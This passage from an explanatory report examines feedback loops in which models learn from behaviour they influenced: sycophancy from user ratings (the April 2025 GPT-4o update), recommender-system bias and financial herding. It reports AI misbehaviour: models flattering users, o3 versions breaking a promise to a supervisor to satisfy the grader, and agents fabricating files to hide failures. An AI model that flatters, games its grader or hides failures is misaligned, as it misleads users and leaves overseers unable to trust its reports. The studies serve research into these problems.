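A few conversations contained signs that the harm had actually happened. In these, users who had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgments and later regretted it gave far fewer thumbs-up than average. For example, some had sent a romantic partner a message Claude had written and then felt it didn't sound like them. But ratings remained above average when users had come to believe something false. So training a model on user ratings may discourage harm that people recognize and still reinforce harm that goes unnoticed.

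This evidence is weaker than experimental evidence. Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and because they rate it as a whole, a thumbs-up may be for something other than the harmful part. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues also found that the share of rated conversations that were potentially harmful rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether this happened because the models had changed, different people were giving ratings, or users had become more willing to discuss personal problems.

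### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favor agreeable answers.

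User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. The small number of users who tried the new version before launch seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests looked good too, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, and OpenAI overruled them because of the positive signals from users. The user test was unlikely to expose flattery, because users' liking for flattery was part of the problem. The X-ray study described earlier had a similar weakness, because its answer key could contain the same errors as the AI.

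By April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem, partly from user feedback, and changed the assistant's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The episode is good evidence that training on user ratings can help make an assistant worse, because OpenAI reached that conclusion about its own product. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account compares the update with an otherwise identical version trained without the ratings. How much the ratings contributed is therefore unknown.

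The episode was also not a full judgment loop. People liked flattery before chatbots existed, so their ratings could have skewed the training even if no earlier model had affected their judgment. To complete the loop, the flattering version would have had to change how people rated later answers, but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model might also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that, rather than just flattery. The grader is whatever process scores the model's answers during training. If the grader always rewards what the developer wants, this strategy produces the same behavior as sincere obedience, so researchers have to distinguish the two.

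Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and a second copy on documents in which the reverse was true. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

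| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The grader's influence grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. It also tended to grow across 14 tests of coding style, though unevenly. In another example, a user asked a late version of the model for an odd number, but hidden data in the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones. In its written reasoning, the model explicitly put the grader first.

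The figures describe unfinished versions of o3, not the one the public used. The graders in the documents were also not ordinary users clicking thumbs-up. But if a model like this had a grader that predicted user approval, it might look for anything that wins approval, including mistakes that raters would overlook. Højmark and colleagues did not test this.

### The oversight loop

Training on approval could cause more damage when the assistant is an agent. Mitchell and colleagues propose a potential loop in which tired users approve plans that are easy to skim, and training on those approvals produces more such plans. This could happen even if the developer wants correct work that someone has checked, because users may approve work that is wrong or that nobody has checked.

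The best-supported claim is that people take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do exactly what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. In other studies they cite, people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. These findings don't show that people become worse at checking the longer they use agents. The studies of fading skill described earlier make that plausible, but none measured how carefully people approve an agent's actions.

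There is also some evidence that approvals shape later models. Developers commonly train on human feedback, which can include ratings from ordinary users, as in the GPT-4o episode. It is less clear how much they train on the permissions people give agents. In Roe and colleagues' experiments with simulated preferences, some traits grew from round to round, which supports the idea that small preferences can accumulate.

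The last link, in which a retrained agent makes its users less careful than the previous agent did, is conjecture. Testing it would require training an agent on approvals from tired users and then measuring how well other people supervise it. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that agents could learn which failures people tend to miss. They cite research in which agents hid failures by fabricating files or replacing sources they couldn't open, but it is also unknown whether training on approvals encourages this.

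One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks people to authorize actions that are already under way as part of a longer plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. Adapting may be harder for these reasons, but only studies that follow the same users for months or years could show whether people adapt.

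### Raters who use AI

Developers also pay people to compare answers. If a rater asks a chatbot which answer is better and submits its choice, the developer records a model's preference as a human's.

The earlier estimate that 33–46% of crowd workers used language models comes from a writing task. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarize research abstracts. They based the estimate on the workers' keystrokes and a program that detects machine-written text, and warned that it might not apply to tasks for which chatbots are less useful.

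A much larger study has since found far less AI use on another platform. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 people with their work records on Prolific, which recruits research participants. All of them used ChatGPT at least weekly. Although 68% had used it for at least one Prolific study, it contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. The share did not clearly rise between December 2022 and February 2026.

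Several details are less reassuring for preference training. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short, fixed answers, as comparisons between two chatbot answers do. Prolific's AI detector covers only open-ended text. Researchers paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 whose chat histories showed that the instructions banned AI. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, so a few people could spoil many of the ratings in a small project. The 1% may also be too low, because most of these workers used other AI services whose histories the researchers did not see.

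How often AI is used to answer surveys appears to depend heavily on the platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people and found AI-assisted answers from under 10% of respondents on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) looked for AI agents that fill in entire surveys, using five tests such as checking for unnatural typing and hiding instructions that only software would read. The share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a Mechanical Turk panel. Among people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed, so some of the online failures were probably false alarms. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

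Such answers can change a survey's results. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on the Mechanical Turk panel and 0.86 among people who took the survey in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the panel's average fell to 1.22, no longer significantly different from the in-person average. Some of those removed may have been human workers who use AI and sincerely approve of it.

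None of these studies covered the contractors who rate answers for AI companies. Those companies may choose and supervise their raters more carefully than a survey researcher can, but the rating tasks may also be longer and more tedious. Some research projects already take precautions against AI use. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), in which people labeled posts about well-being, the researchers banned AI, blocked known AI agents and flagged anyone who copied the text of a post. They acknowledge that no procedure can rule out AI use completely.

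These safeguards check for AI use during the task, so they would not catch a rater who works without AI but has come to prefer the style of a familiar assistant. Roe and colleagues raise this possibility, citing Qiu and colleagues. It may matter more than copying for the judgment loop, because excluding AI from the rating session would not restore the rater's earlier preferences.

### How much user approval counts

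Developers can reply that user approval is only one of several signals. OpenAI says it also considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its Model Spec, its written principles for how its models should behave. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, say training has moved well beyond human feedback alone and often uses artificial examples generated from written principles. For some tasks, developers can check answers automatically. But Sharma and colleagues also say human feedback is still central.

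Their own experiment suggests that the other signals help, but not enough. They wrote 360 requests designed to draw out answers that could distort users' judgment, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. A reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the answer it scored highest from samples of different sizes. Picking from a larger sample did not substantially change the share of potentially harmful answers. So, unlike the raw thumbs ratings, this reward model did not favor such answers, but it did not select against them either. The requests were artificial, so the result may not hold for ordinary conversations.

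Developers also increasingly replace human raters with AI models. A model does not get tired, and a developer can give it written principles to follow. But a model that learned to judge from earlier human ratings may have learned the raters' weaknesses too. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the shift to AI raters also makes it harder to rely on human feedback to correct a model that has gone wrong.

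The weight developers give to user approval can determine which answer scores higher. Suppose a candid answer beats a flattering one by 0.5 points on all the other signals combined but trails it by 2 points on approval. If approval makes up 10% of the total score, the candid answer wins by 0.25 points. If it makes up 25%, the flattering answer wins by about 0.13 points. When two answers tie on everything else, as they might on a question about a friendship, even a tiny weight on approval means the answer users prefer wins.

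OpenAI did not give the weights in its two accounts. It disclosed only that the thumbs ratings supplemented a stronger primary signal and that the combination turned out badly. After the episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and would block a launch over behavior problems, even if users liked the model in tests. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, November 2026) still described developers' efforts against sycophancy and emotional dependence as uneven and only partly transparent.

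## What do recommender systems show?

Recommender systems choose the videos, posts and products that people see online. They are the longest-running case of models that learn from behavior they have influenced. A platform shows each user a selection, logs what the user clicks and regularly retrains its model on the log.

A social media platform can show each user only a small fraction of its posts. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, the roughly 42 million people who use X (formerly Twitter) each day write about 400 million posts, and each of them reads only a few hundred. The platform removes illegal posts, picks a set of candidates for each user and ranks them. Most platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to react to them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content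 on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of reaction, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for two minutes.

Unlike a diagnosis in the clinic, a click is a reliable record of what someone picked. But users can pick only from the items on the screen, so the log omits videos they would have loved but never saw.

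### How a small head start grows

Exposure bias is the distortion that occurs because people can react only to what a system shows them. Suppose a music service has two equally good songs, and one in ten people who see either one plays it. On the first day, the service happens to show song A to 550 visitors and song B to 450, so A gets 55 plays and B gets 45. If the service then shows the songs in proportion to their plays, A keeps its lead indefinitely, even though people don't prefer it to B.

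A's lead grows if the service favors the more popular song more strongly than that. If it shows the songs in proportion to the square of the previous day's plays, A's share of displays rises from 55% to 60%, 69%, 83% and 96%, and passes 99% on the sixth day. The log then looks like evidence of an overwhelming preference for A.

The service could avoid this mistake by dividing each song's plays by its displays, which gives 10% for both. But it would still have trouble with songs that few people have seen. If it shows a new song to ten visitors, there is a 35% chance that none of them plays it, even if its true play rate is also 10%. A service that always shows the song with the highest measured play rate would then drop the new one and never collect the data that could correct the error. To collect that data, it has to explore, which means sometimes showing songs that it doesn't expect to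 do best.

### Simulations with fixed and changing tastes

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, every user picked one item they had not tried, based on its position in the recommended list and a rough estimate of how much they would like it. An item in tenth place was weighted about a sixth as heavily as an equally appealing item in first place.

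The researchers tested four common kinds of recommender, along with a random ranking and an ideal one based on users' true tastes, and measured how much similar users' choices overlapped. When they trained each recommender only once, the overlap rose slightly above its level under the ideal ranking and then fell back. When they retrained in every round, all four recommenders pushed the overlap above the ideal level. The overlap kept growing with further rounds, but the benefit users got from their choices did not grow to match. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbor's.

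A company might not notice this, because its current recommender influences the clicks it logs. If it tests a new recommender by how well it predicts those clicks, one that resembles the current recommender has an unfair advantage. Chaney and colleagues point out that academic research has the same problem when it uses public data from sites that already recommend items.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, allowed tastes to change as well. In their simplest version, each time a person sees an item, their interest in it changes as follows:

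new interest = (1 + k) × old interest + b.

If b is 0 and k is 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings and keeps growing without limit. If k is −0.1, perhaps because the person gets bored, it shrinks to 0.35 and approaches zero. Jiang and colleagues call interest "degenerate" if it moves arbitrarily far from where it started, toward either fascination or dislike. They also prove a result that allows for chance. Roughly, interest or dislike eventually passes any given level and stays beyond it if each change is limited in size and strong feelings in either direction strengthen, on average, by at least some fixed amount.

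When tastes behave like this, the recommender determines how quickly they become extreme. In simulations where users saw five of 100 items at a time, recommenders with perfect information about users produced extreme interests faster than recommenders that had to learn from clicks. Random recommendations produced them most slowly but did not prevent them. Adding a little randomness to the perfectly informed recommender's choices sped up the process, because it uncovered items whose appeal grew even faster, but adding more slowed it down.

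Adding new items at a steady rate helped more. It stopped interests from drifting without limit under the random recommender and the two that explored while learning from clicks, but not under the two perfectly informed systems, which did not explore. These results assume that clicking on an item makes people more interested in it. Jiang and colleagues used only synthetic data, and they note that researchers can't observe people's interests directly.

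### Correcting the log

One remedy is to correct for which items the system recommended. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, imagine one person who likes dramas and horror films and another who likes dramas and science fiction. A service happens to recommend dramas to both. Both rate them highly, so the service recommends more dramas and treats the two as having the same taste.

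Their correction weights each rating by one divided by the probability that the service would recommend that film to that person. Suppose each of 1,000 users has a 90% chance of getting a drama and a 10% chance of getting a science fiction film. About 900 see the drama and about 100 the science fiction film. Each drama rating then has a weight of 1.11 and each science fiction rating a weight of 10, so both films count as if all 1,000 users had seen them. The service can calculate the weights because its software set the probabilities.

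This fails for a film that had no chance of appearing, since its weight would be infinite. The problem is common because many services never recommend the same film to the same person twice. Krauth and colleagues therefore fill the gaps with ratings from rounds in which the film could have appeared. Their basic method assumes that people would still rate the film the same way, so the method would need an additional model of changing tastes to handle the users Jiang and colleagues describe.

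In a simulation adapted from one by Chaney and colleagues, the correction reduced the average squared error of predicted ratings by 9%, compared with 5% for the best earlier correction. In most of the other tests, a recommender that learned from randomly chosen items did even better.

The correction had mixed effects on sameness. In a simulation based on real film ratings, it made recommendations to different users less alike. In a version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation, it made them more alike, and so did training on randomly chosen items. Krauth and colleagues conclude that feedback does not always cause sameness, and that the type of model and the amount of data can matter more. Some of the excess overlap that Chaney and colleagues found may therefore have come from recommenders too simple to represent unusual tastes.

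Hardt's result that retraining can eventually rank items by quality is another reason for optimism. It holds even if a platform shows some kinds of video far more than others, as long as every kind keeps getting some viewers. The music service that dropped a song after ten displays would not meet this condition.

### Experiments on YouTube

Critics of YouTube have claimed that its recommendations create filter bubbles, in which people see mostly what they already agree with. They have also claimed that the recommendations lead people down rabbit holes of increasingly extreme videos.

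Early studies had conflicting results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one by Ribeiro and colleagues, who examined 330,000 videos and found that recommendations led from milder political channels to more extreme ones. Brown and colleagues had 527 people click through recommendations following fixed rules and found little sign of filter bubbles, though the recommendations leaned moderately conservative. Neither team could determine what people would have watched without the recommendations.

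Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) estimated this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, using automated accounts that copied the viewing histories of 125 real people. For each person, four bots first watched the same 60 videos. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed the recommendations. One chose the top video in the sidebar, another chose a random video from the sidebar, and the third chose a random video from the homepage.

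On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched. The difference was small for viewers of centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. Recommendations did not become more extreme as the bots watched more videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, and far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. They stayed on the homepage longer, especially after a long far-right history.

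These results are evidence against the idea that YouTube was pushing most viewers toward extremes in 2021 and 2022. They may not apply to the period before 2019, when YouTube substantially changed its recommendations. Earlier recommendations had also influenced what real viewers watched, and over the years may have helped form the tastes that the researchers attributed to the viewers themselves. Bots have no tastes that could change, so experiments with them can't measure this effect.

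*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether recommendations change people's opinions. Two of the researchers, Chaney and Stewart, also worked on the 2017 simulation. The four experiments had 8,883 participants and used a copy of YouTube's interface with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three, participants watched up to five videos, choosing each one after the first from four recommendations. For some participants, two of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others, three did.

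The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12. If people had picked at random, the shift would have been about 12 points in each case. But opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the only significant changes in policy views were 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, both in the same experiment. Moderates' opinions did depend on whether their first video was liberal or conservative, so the questions could detect a change. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned some people increasingly extreme videos and again found little effect on opinions.

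Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, so the experiments can't rule out effects that build up over years or occur only in a few vulnerable people. The experiments also did not complete the feedback loop, because the researchers had collected the network of recommendations in advance and did not retrain a model on what participants chose.

The experiments are consistent with Chaney and colleagues' simulation, in which recommendations changed behavior while tastes stayed fixed. At least for political opinions over a short period, they are harder to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' assumption that tastes change quickly.

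### What people react to and what they want

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement reflects what people want to see. For each of 806 Twitter users, in February 2023, they collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. Users rated all the posts without knowing why each had been included. The table compares the algorithm's posts with the latest ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings typically vary.

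| Rating | Algorithm's posts compared with latest posts |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Judging by its log, users seemed to be getting what they wanted, but they said they would rather have had different political posts. The comparison may understate the algorithm's influence, because users often find accounts to follow through its recommendations and people who post may have learned to write the kind of posts it promotes.

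Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggest how the gap could reinforce itself. They asked 715 American users of X about their personal values and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users' values matched those in posts from accounts they followed fairly well (an average correlation of 0.30), but correlated negatively with the values the algorithm promoted (−0.15). The mismatch was clear for Democrats (−0.23) and slight for Republicans (−0.04), and it disappeared for Republicans in a repeat of the study.

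Epstein and colleagues think replies may be responsible. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they also replied to posts they disagreed with, and Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that conflicted with their values than to posts that fitted them. In the code Twitter published in 2023, the ranking can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it, and argue with those too. The researchers have not tested whether this happens, and their data on individual reactions come from only 149 people.

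A platform could instead rank posts by what users say they want. When Milli and colleagues reordered each user's posts this way, the top ten contained less anger and hostility, mainly because they included fewer posts from the user's political opponents. Hostility toward those opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 posts per user to choose from, so a platform choosing from millions might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome.

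Platforms can also use language models to assess what a post says as well as who clicked on it. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) says that recommenders built on generative models could make filter bubbles worse or help to counter them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tried the second possibility in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, an experiment later published in *Science*. For ten days, they used a language model to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers, so that some saw more posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party and others saw fewer.

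The change affected how participants felt about the other party, and seeing more hostile posts immediately made people sadder and angrier. Milli and colleagues add that moving hostile posts down the feed did not reduce how often users liked and shared posts. A platform might therefore be able to show less hostility without losing likes and shares.

Other experiments have found no such effect on feelings. Milli and colleagues cite a study by Guess and colleagues, who changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and found no significant effect on how people felt about the other party. Liu and colleagues also found almost none. The results may differ because Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts, whereas the other two studies changed the ranking method or the political slant of what people saw.

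### Changed tastes and worse judgments

A change in taste is not necessarily a mistake. If a music service turns a casual jazz listener into an obsessive one, her interest may count as degenerate in Jiang and colleagues' model, but there is no correct level of interest to compare it with. Chaney and colleagues assigned each simulated user a true level of enjoyment for every item, so they could tell that users had gained nothing. Real platforms do not have these figures. Users' stated wishes are the nearest substitute, but people may sincerely want a feed that leaves them badly informed about their opponents.

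Diagnosing an illness differs from choosing a recommended song because a diagnosis has a right answer, and the doctor has to find it herself rather than pick what she likes from a list. The two tasks become more alike when doctors start from a model's short list. An illness missing from that list then becomes rarer in the training data, as does a song that listeners are never shown.

The remedy does not carry over so easily to the clinic. A platform can give more weight to clicks on rarely shown items because each click is still an accurate record of what someone chose. If the clinic gave more weight to diagnoses of illnesses that the software rarely suggests, it could restore some balance between illnesses in the data. But this would not correct any wrong diagnoses, and it would give some of them more weight.

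## What does herding in financial markets show?

Investors who watch one another trade can see that someone bought a share, but not whether the buyer had learned something about the company or was copying the previous buyer. Economists who study herding have shown that, in these conditions, thousands of decisions can carry no more information than the first two. A clinic's database has the same limitation, because it records what doctors decided but not what each of them knew.

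### How a crowd settles on the wrong answer

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. They all know that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private signal, a piece of evidence only she can see, and all the signals are equally reliable. Of the 100 signals, 99 favor B, but the one person whose signal favors A arrives first and chooses A. The second person sees this choice. Her own signal for B cancels out the first person's signal for A, so she goes by the original odds and chooses A too.

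The second person would have chosen A whatever her signal was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. The third person is therefore in the same position, and so is everyone after her. All 100 people eat at A, although their signals together make it almost certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, named this process an informational cascade, in which people do best to follow those ahead of them regardless of their own information. In the simplest version of their model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person sees the earlier choices but not the information behind them.

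Suppose each signal is right two times in three. The first person follows her signal. The second person does the same if her signal agrees with the first person's choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and she flips a coin.

If the first two people make the same choice, the third should copy them even if her own signal disagrees. The first choice reveals one signal for certain. The second probably reveals another, although it could be a coin flip. Even allowing for the third person's contrary signal, there is a 56% chance that the others are right. The fourth person knows that the third would have copied in any case, so she learns nothing from the third choice and copies too. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

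The first two people start a correct cascade with a probability of 5/9 and a wrong one with a probability of 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases the process begins again, so the chance that the group ends up in a wrong cascade is

(2/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29%.

A person who ignored everyone else would be wrong 33% of the time, so watching others hardly helps. Adding more people doesn't help either, because a cascade almost always starts within the first ten and never ends on its own. If people could instead see one another's signals and went with the majority, a group of 11 would be wrong 12% of the time and a group of 101 only 0.03%.

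### Why following is an externality

Each follower makes the best choice she can with what she knows, but she hides her signal from everyone behind her. Banerjee calls this harm to others the "herd externality". If the second person in his example had followed her own signal, the third would have known about one signal for A and one for B, and would have followed her own signal to restaurant B. Everyone after her would have gone to B too.

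In the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, a person who flips a coin considers the two options equally good, so following their own signal instead would leave them no worse off. If everyone in that position did so, the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from 29% to 20%. They have no reason to prefer this, however, because all the benefit goes to people further back in the line. Banerjee finds that people who don't yet know their place in line may all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

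A cascade is also easy to break, because it is based on the evidence of the first two people to agree, however many have followed them. If someone published a single contrary signal in the example above, people whose own signals differed from the crowd's choice would start to act on those signals again. Someone with unusually good information can break a cascade in the same way.

Cascades may already occur in medicine without AI. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Zhang in which patients refused good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had turned those kidneys down.

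### Rows of data without information

A model trained on a cascade can be more misled than the people in it. Suppose 100 people in a row make the same choice. Someone who understands cascades knows that only the first two choices matter and that the crowd has a 71% chance of being right. A model trained to imitate the record learns to make that choice with near certainty, and one contrary choice would no longer make much difference.

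AI advice can start a cascade even when nobody sees a colleague's decision. Suppose a model's diagnosis for a certain pattern of symptoms has an 80% chance of being right, and each doctor has an independent private signal that is right two times in three. When the two disagree, the model is still right two times in three, so a sensible doctor always follows it. Her recorded diagnosis then just repeats the model's output, and even 1,000 such diagnoses add no information. If the clinic had recorded the doctors' private signals instead, it could have found the right answer almost every time by combining them.

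*The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) builds the same effect into a model of the whole economy, where work that people delegate to AI mostly repeats what the training data already contain. In this model, the data-quality externality persists even when AI becomes twenty times better at processing data. How people use AI and how informative the data are barely change, because better processing can't recover information that nobody recorded.

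Real doctors are sometimes sure enough to overrule the model, so their records still contain some of what Hardt calls the stable signal. In a cascade, the extreme case, that signal shrinks to zero.

### How prices weaken a cascade

A share gets more expensive as people buy it, whereas a popular restaurant may charge the same as an empty one. Suppose a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth 0 or 100, and each trader has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50, and the first two traders buy. Their purchases raise the share's expected value to about 84.

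A third trader has bad news, which lowers her estimate to 70. If the price were still 50, she would buy anyway and the cascade would begin. But if it has risen to 84, she does better to sell. Her sale reveals her bad news, and the price falls.

Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, show that such price changes prevent herding if traders are uncertain only about how an event affects the asset's value. Herding can return if traders are also uncertain whether any event has happened, but it need not distort prices, because the market gives less weight to trades made during herding. If the quality of traders' information is uncertain too, Avery and Zemsky find that herding can briefly push prices well away from the asset's true value.

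A trader who correctly disagrees with the crowd makes a profit, and the more people she disagrees with, the better the price she gets. The clinic has nothing that works like a price, so a doctor gets no such reward for correctly disagreeing with the model, and agreeing doesn't put her at a greater disadvantage when all her colleagues agree too.

### Herding in the laboratory

Researchers can't easily detect herding in real trading data, because they don't know what private information each trader had. Many investors may sell on the same day because they all read the same bad news. Economists call this spurious herding. In a laboratory, researchers give each trader private information and can see who ignores it.

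Cipriani and Guarino (2008), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, ran a trading experiment with financial professionals. In one version, traders knew that there was news about the asset, so the price fully reflected earlier trades and herding was never profitable. In another, there might have been no news, so the price responded less to each trade and following the crowd could be profitable. The professionals seldom herded in the first version. They herded more in the second, but less than theory predicts.

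In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated the experiment with language models in place of the professionals. They gave four models, including two versions of Claude, instructions that closely followed the originals. They asked each model what it would do after a good signal and after a bad one. The table uses updated figures that they presented in June 2026. "Herded" means that a trader would follow the majority of earlier trades regardless of the signal.

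| Type of trader | Acted on the signal | Herded | Traded against the crowd whatever the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, news certain | 46% | 5% | 9% |
| AI, news certain | 61% | 0% | 9% |
| Professionals, news uncertain | 51% | 6% | 2% |
| AI, news uncertain | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| AI with advice on making a profit, news uncertain | 19% | 47% | 7% |

In most of the remaining decisions, traders acted on one signal but not the other, or didn't trade at all.

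The models avoided herding mainly because they ignored what other traders had done. In one round, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, which would have been correct if nobody had traded. Given the earlier trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, both above the price, so the model should have bought in either case.

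This mistake cost the models money but would have helped other traders, because every trade revealed a private signal. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximize profit, the models herded in almost half of their decisions, only when it was profitable, and their average expected profit roughly quadrupled. Hansen and Lee expect financial institutions to adjust their models similarly, so herding may be more common in commercial use.

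The models were also sensitive to details that should not matter. When green stood for good news and red for bad news, they acted on their signals 99% of the time. When the researchers swapped the colors, the figure fell to 51%, and the models traded against their signals in a quarter of decisions.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results about how AI traders behave. Hansen and Lee cite one by Henning and colleagues in which language models priced assets close to their true value. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) instead finds that AI traders closely follow patterns known from research on human investors, and act on their stated expectations more consistently than people do. *Machine Spirits* (2026) put six AI traders in a simple market for 50 periods and found that behavior varied widely between language models. A market's behavior may therefore depend on which models its traders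 use and how many use the same one.

Human professionals also vary. In experiments by Cipriani, De Filippis and colleagues, professional traders avoided the price bubbles that students had produced in earlier studies, and they pooled their private information better. But the 2021 survey of research on cascades describes a field experiment at the Chicago Board of Trade in which financial professionals followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own signals.

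### Acting alike without copying

Traders can make the same mistake without watching one another. If two funds use the same model and give it the same news, they may place the same order at the same moment. Hiding other people's trades would stop imitation but wouldn't prevent these matching orders. Hansen and Lee's experiment can't measure this danger because the researchers gave traders separate private signals. Real traders who ask the same chatbot about the same company may share a single signal.

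In the best-known example, from August 2007, several hedge funds that chose trades with computer models suddenly suffered record losses, while the wider stock market barely moved for the first two days. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than the market the day before and bet against those that had done better.

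The simulated strategy lost 1.16% on August 7, 2.83% on August 8 and 2.86% on August 9. In 2006, its daily returns had typically varied by only about half a percentage point. Many real funds traded with borrowed money, which multiplied their losses. At one level of borrowing that Khandani and Lo describe, the three-day loss of 6.85% would have grown to about 27%.

On August 10, the strategy gained 5.92%. If bad news about the companies had caused the losses, prices probably would not have recovered so quickly. Khandani and Lo think that at least one large fund had to sell its holdings in a hurry, perhaps to repay loans after losing money elsewhere. Its sales moved prices in ways that hurt other funds with similar holdings. Those funds sold too, causing further losses and more selling. Funds whose portfolios overlapped most with the first seller's lost the most, and the portfolios overlapped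 because the funds had built them by similar methods.

Khandani and Lo (2008), in a follow-up under the same title, used records of individual trades and found signs that the selling had begun in July. They also found that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had pulled back during the worst week, so each sale moved prices further. In both papers, they caution that their evidence is indirect and their explanation tentative.

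The episode differs from the judgment loop in two ways. Price changes spread losses from fund to fund within days, without anyone retraining a model. Prices also recovered much of their losses within days, once the forced selling eased, whereas nothing comparable would correct a wrong diagnosis that every doctor had accepted.

### Why more traders may not help

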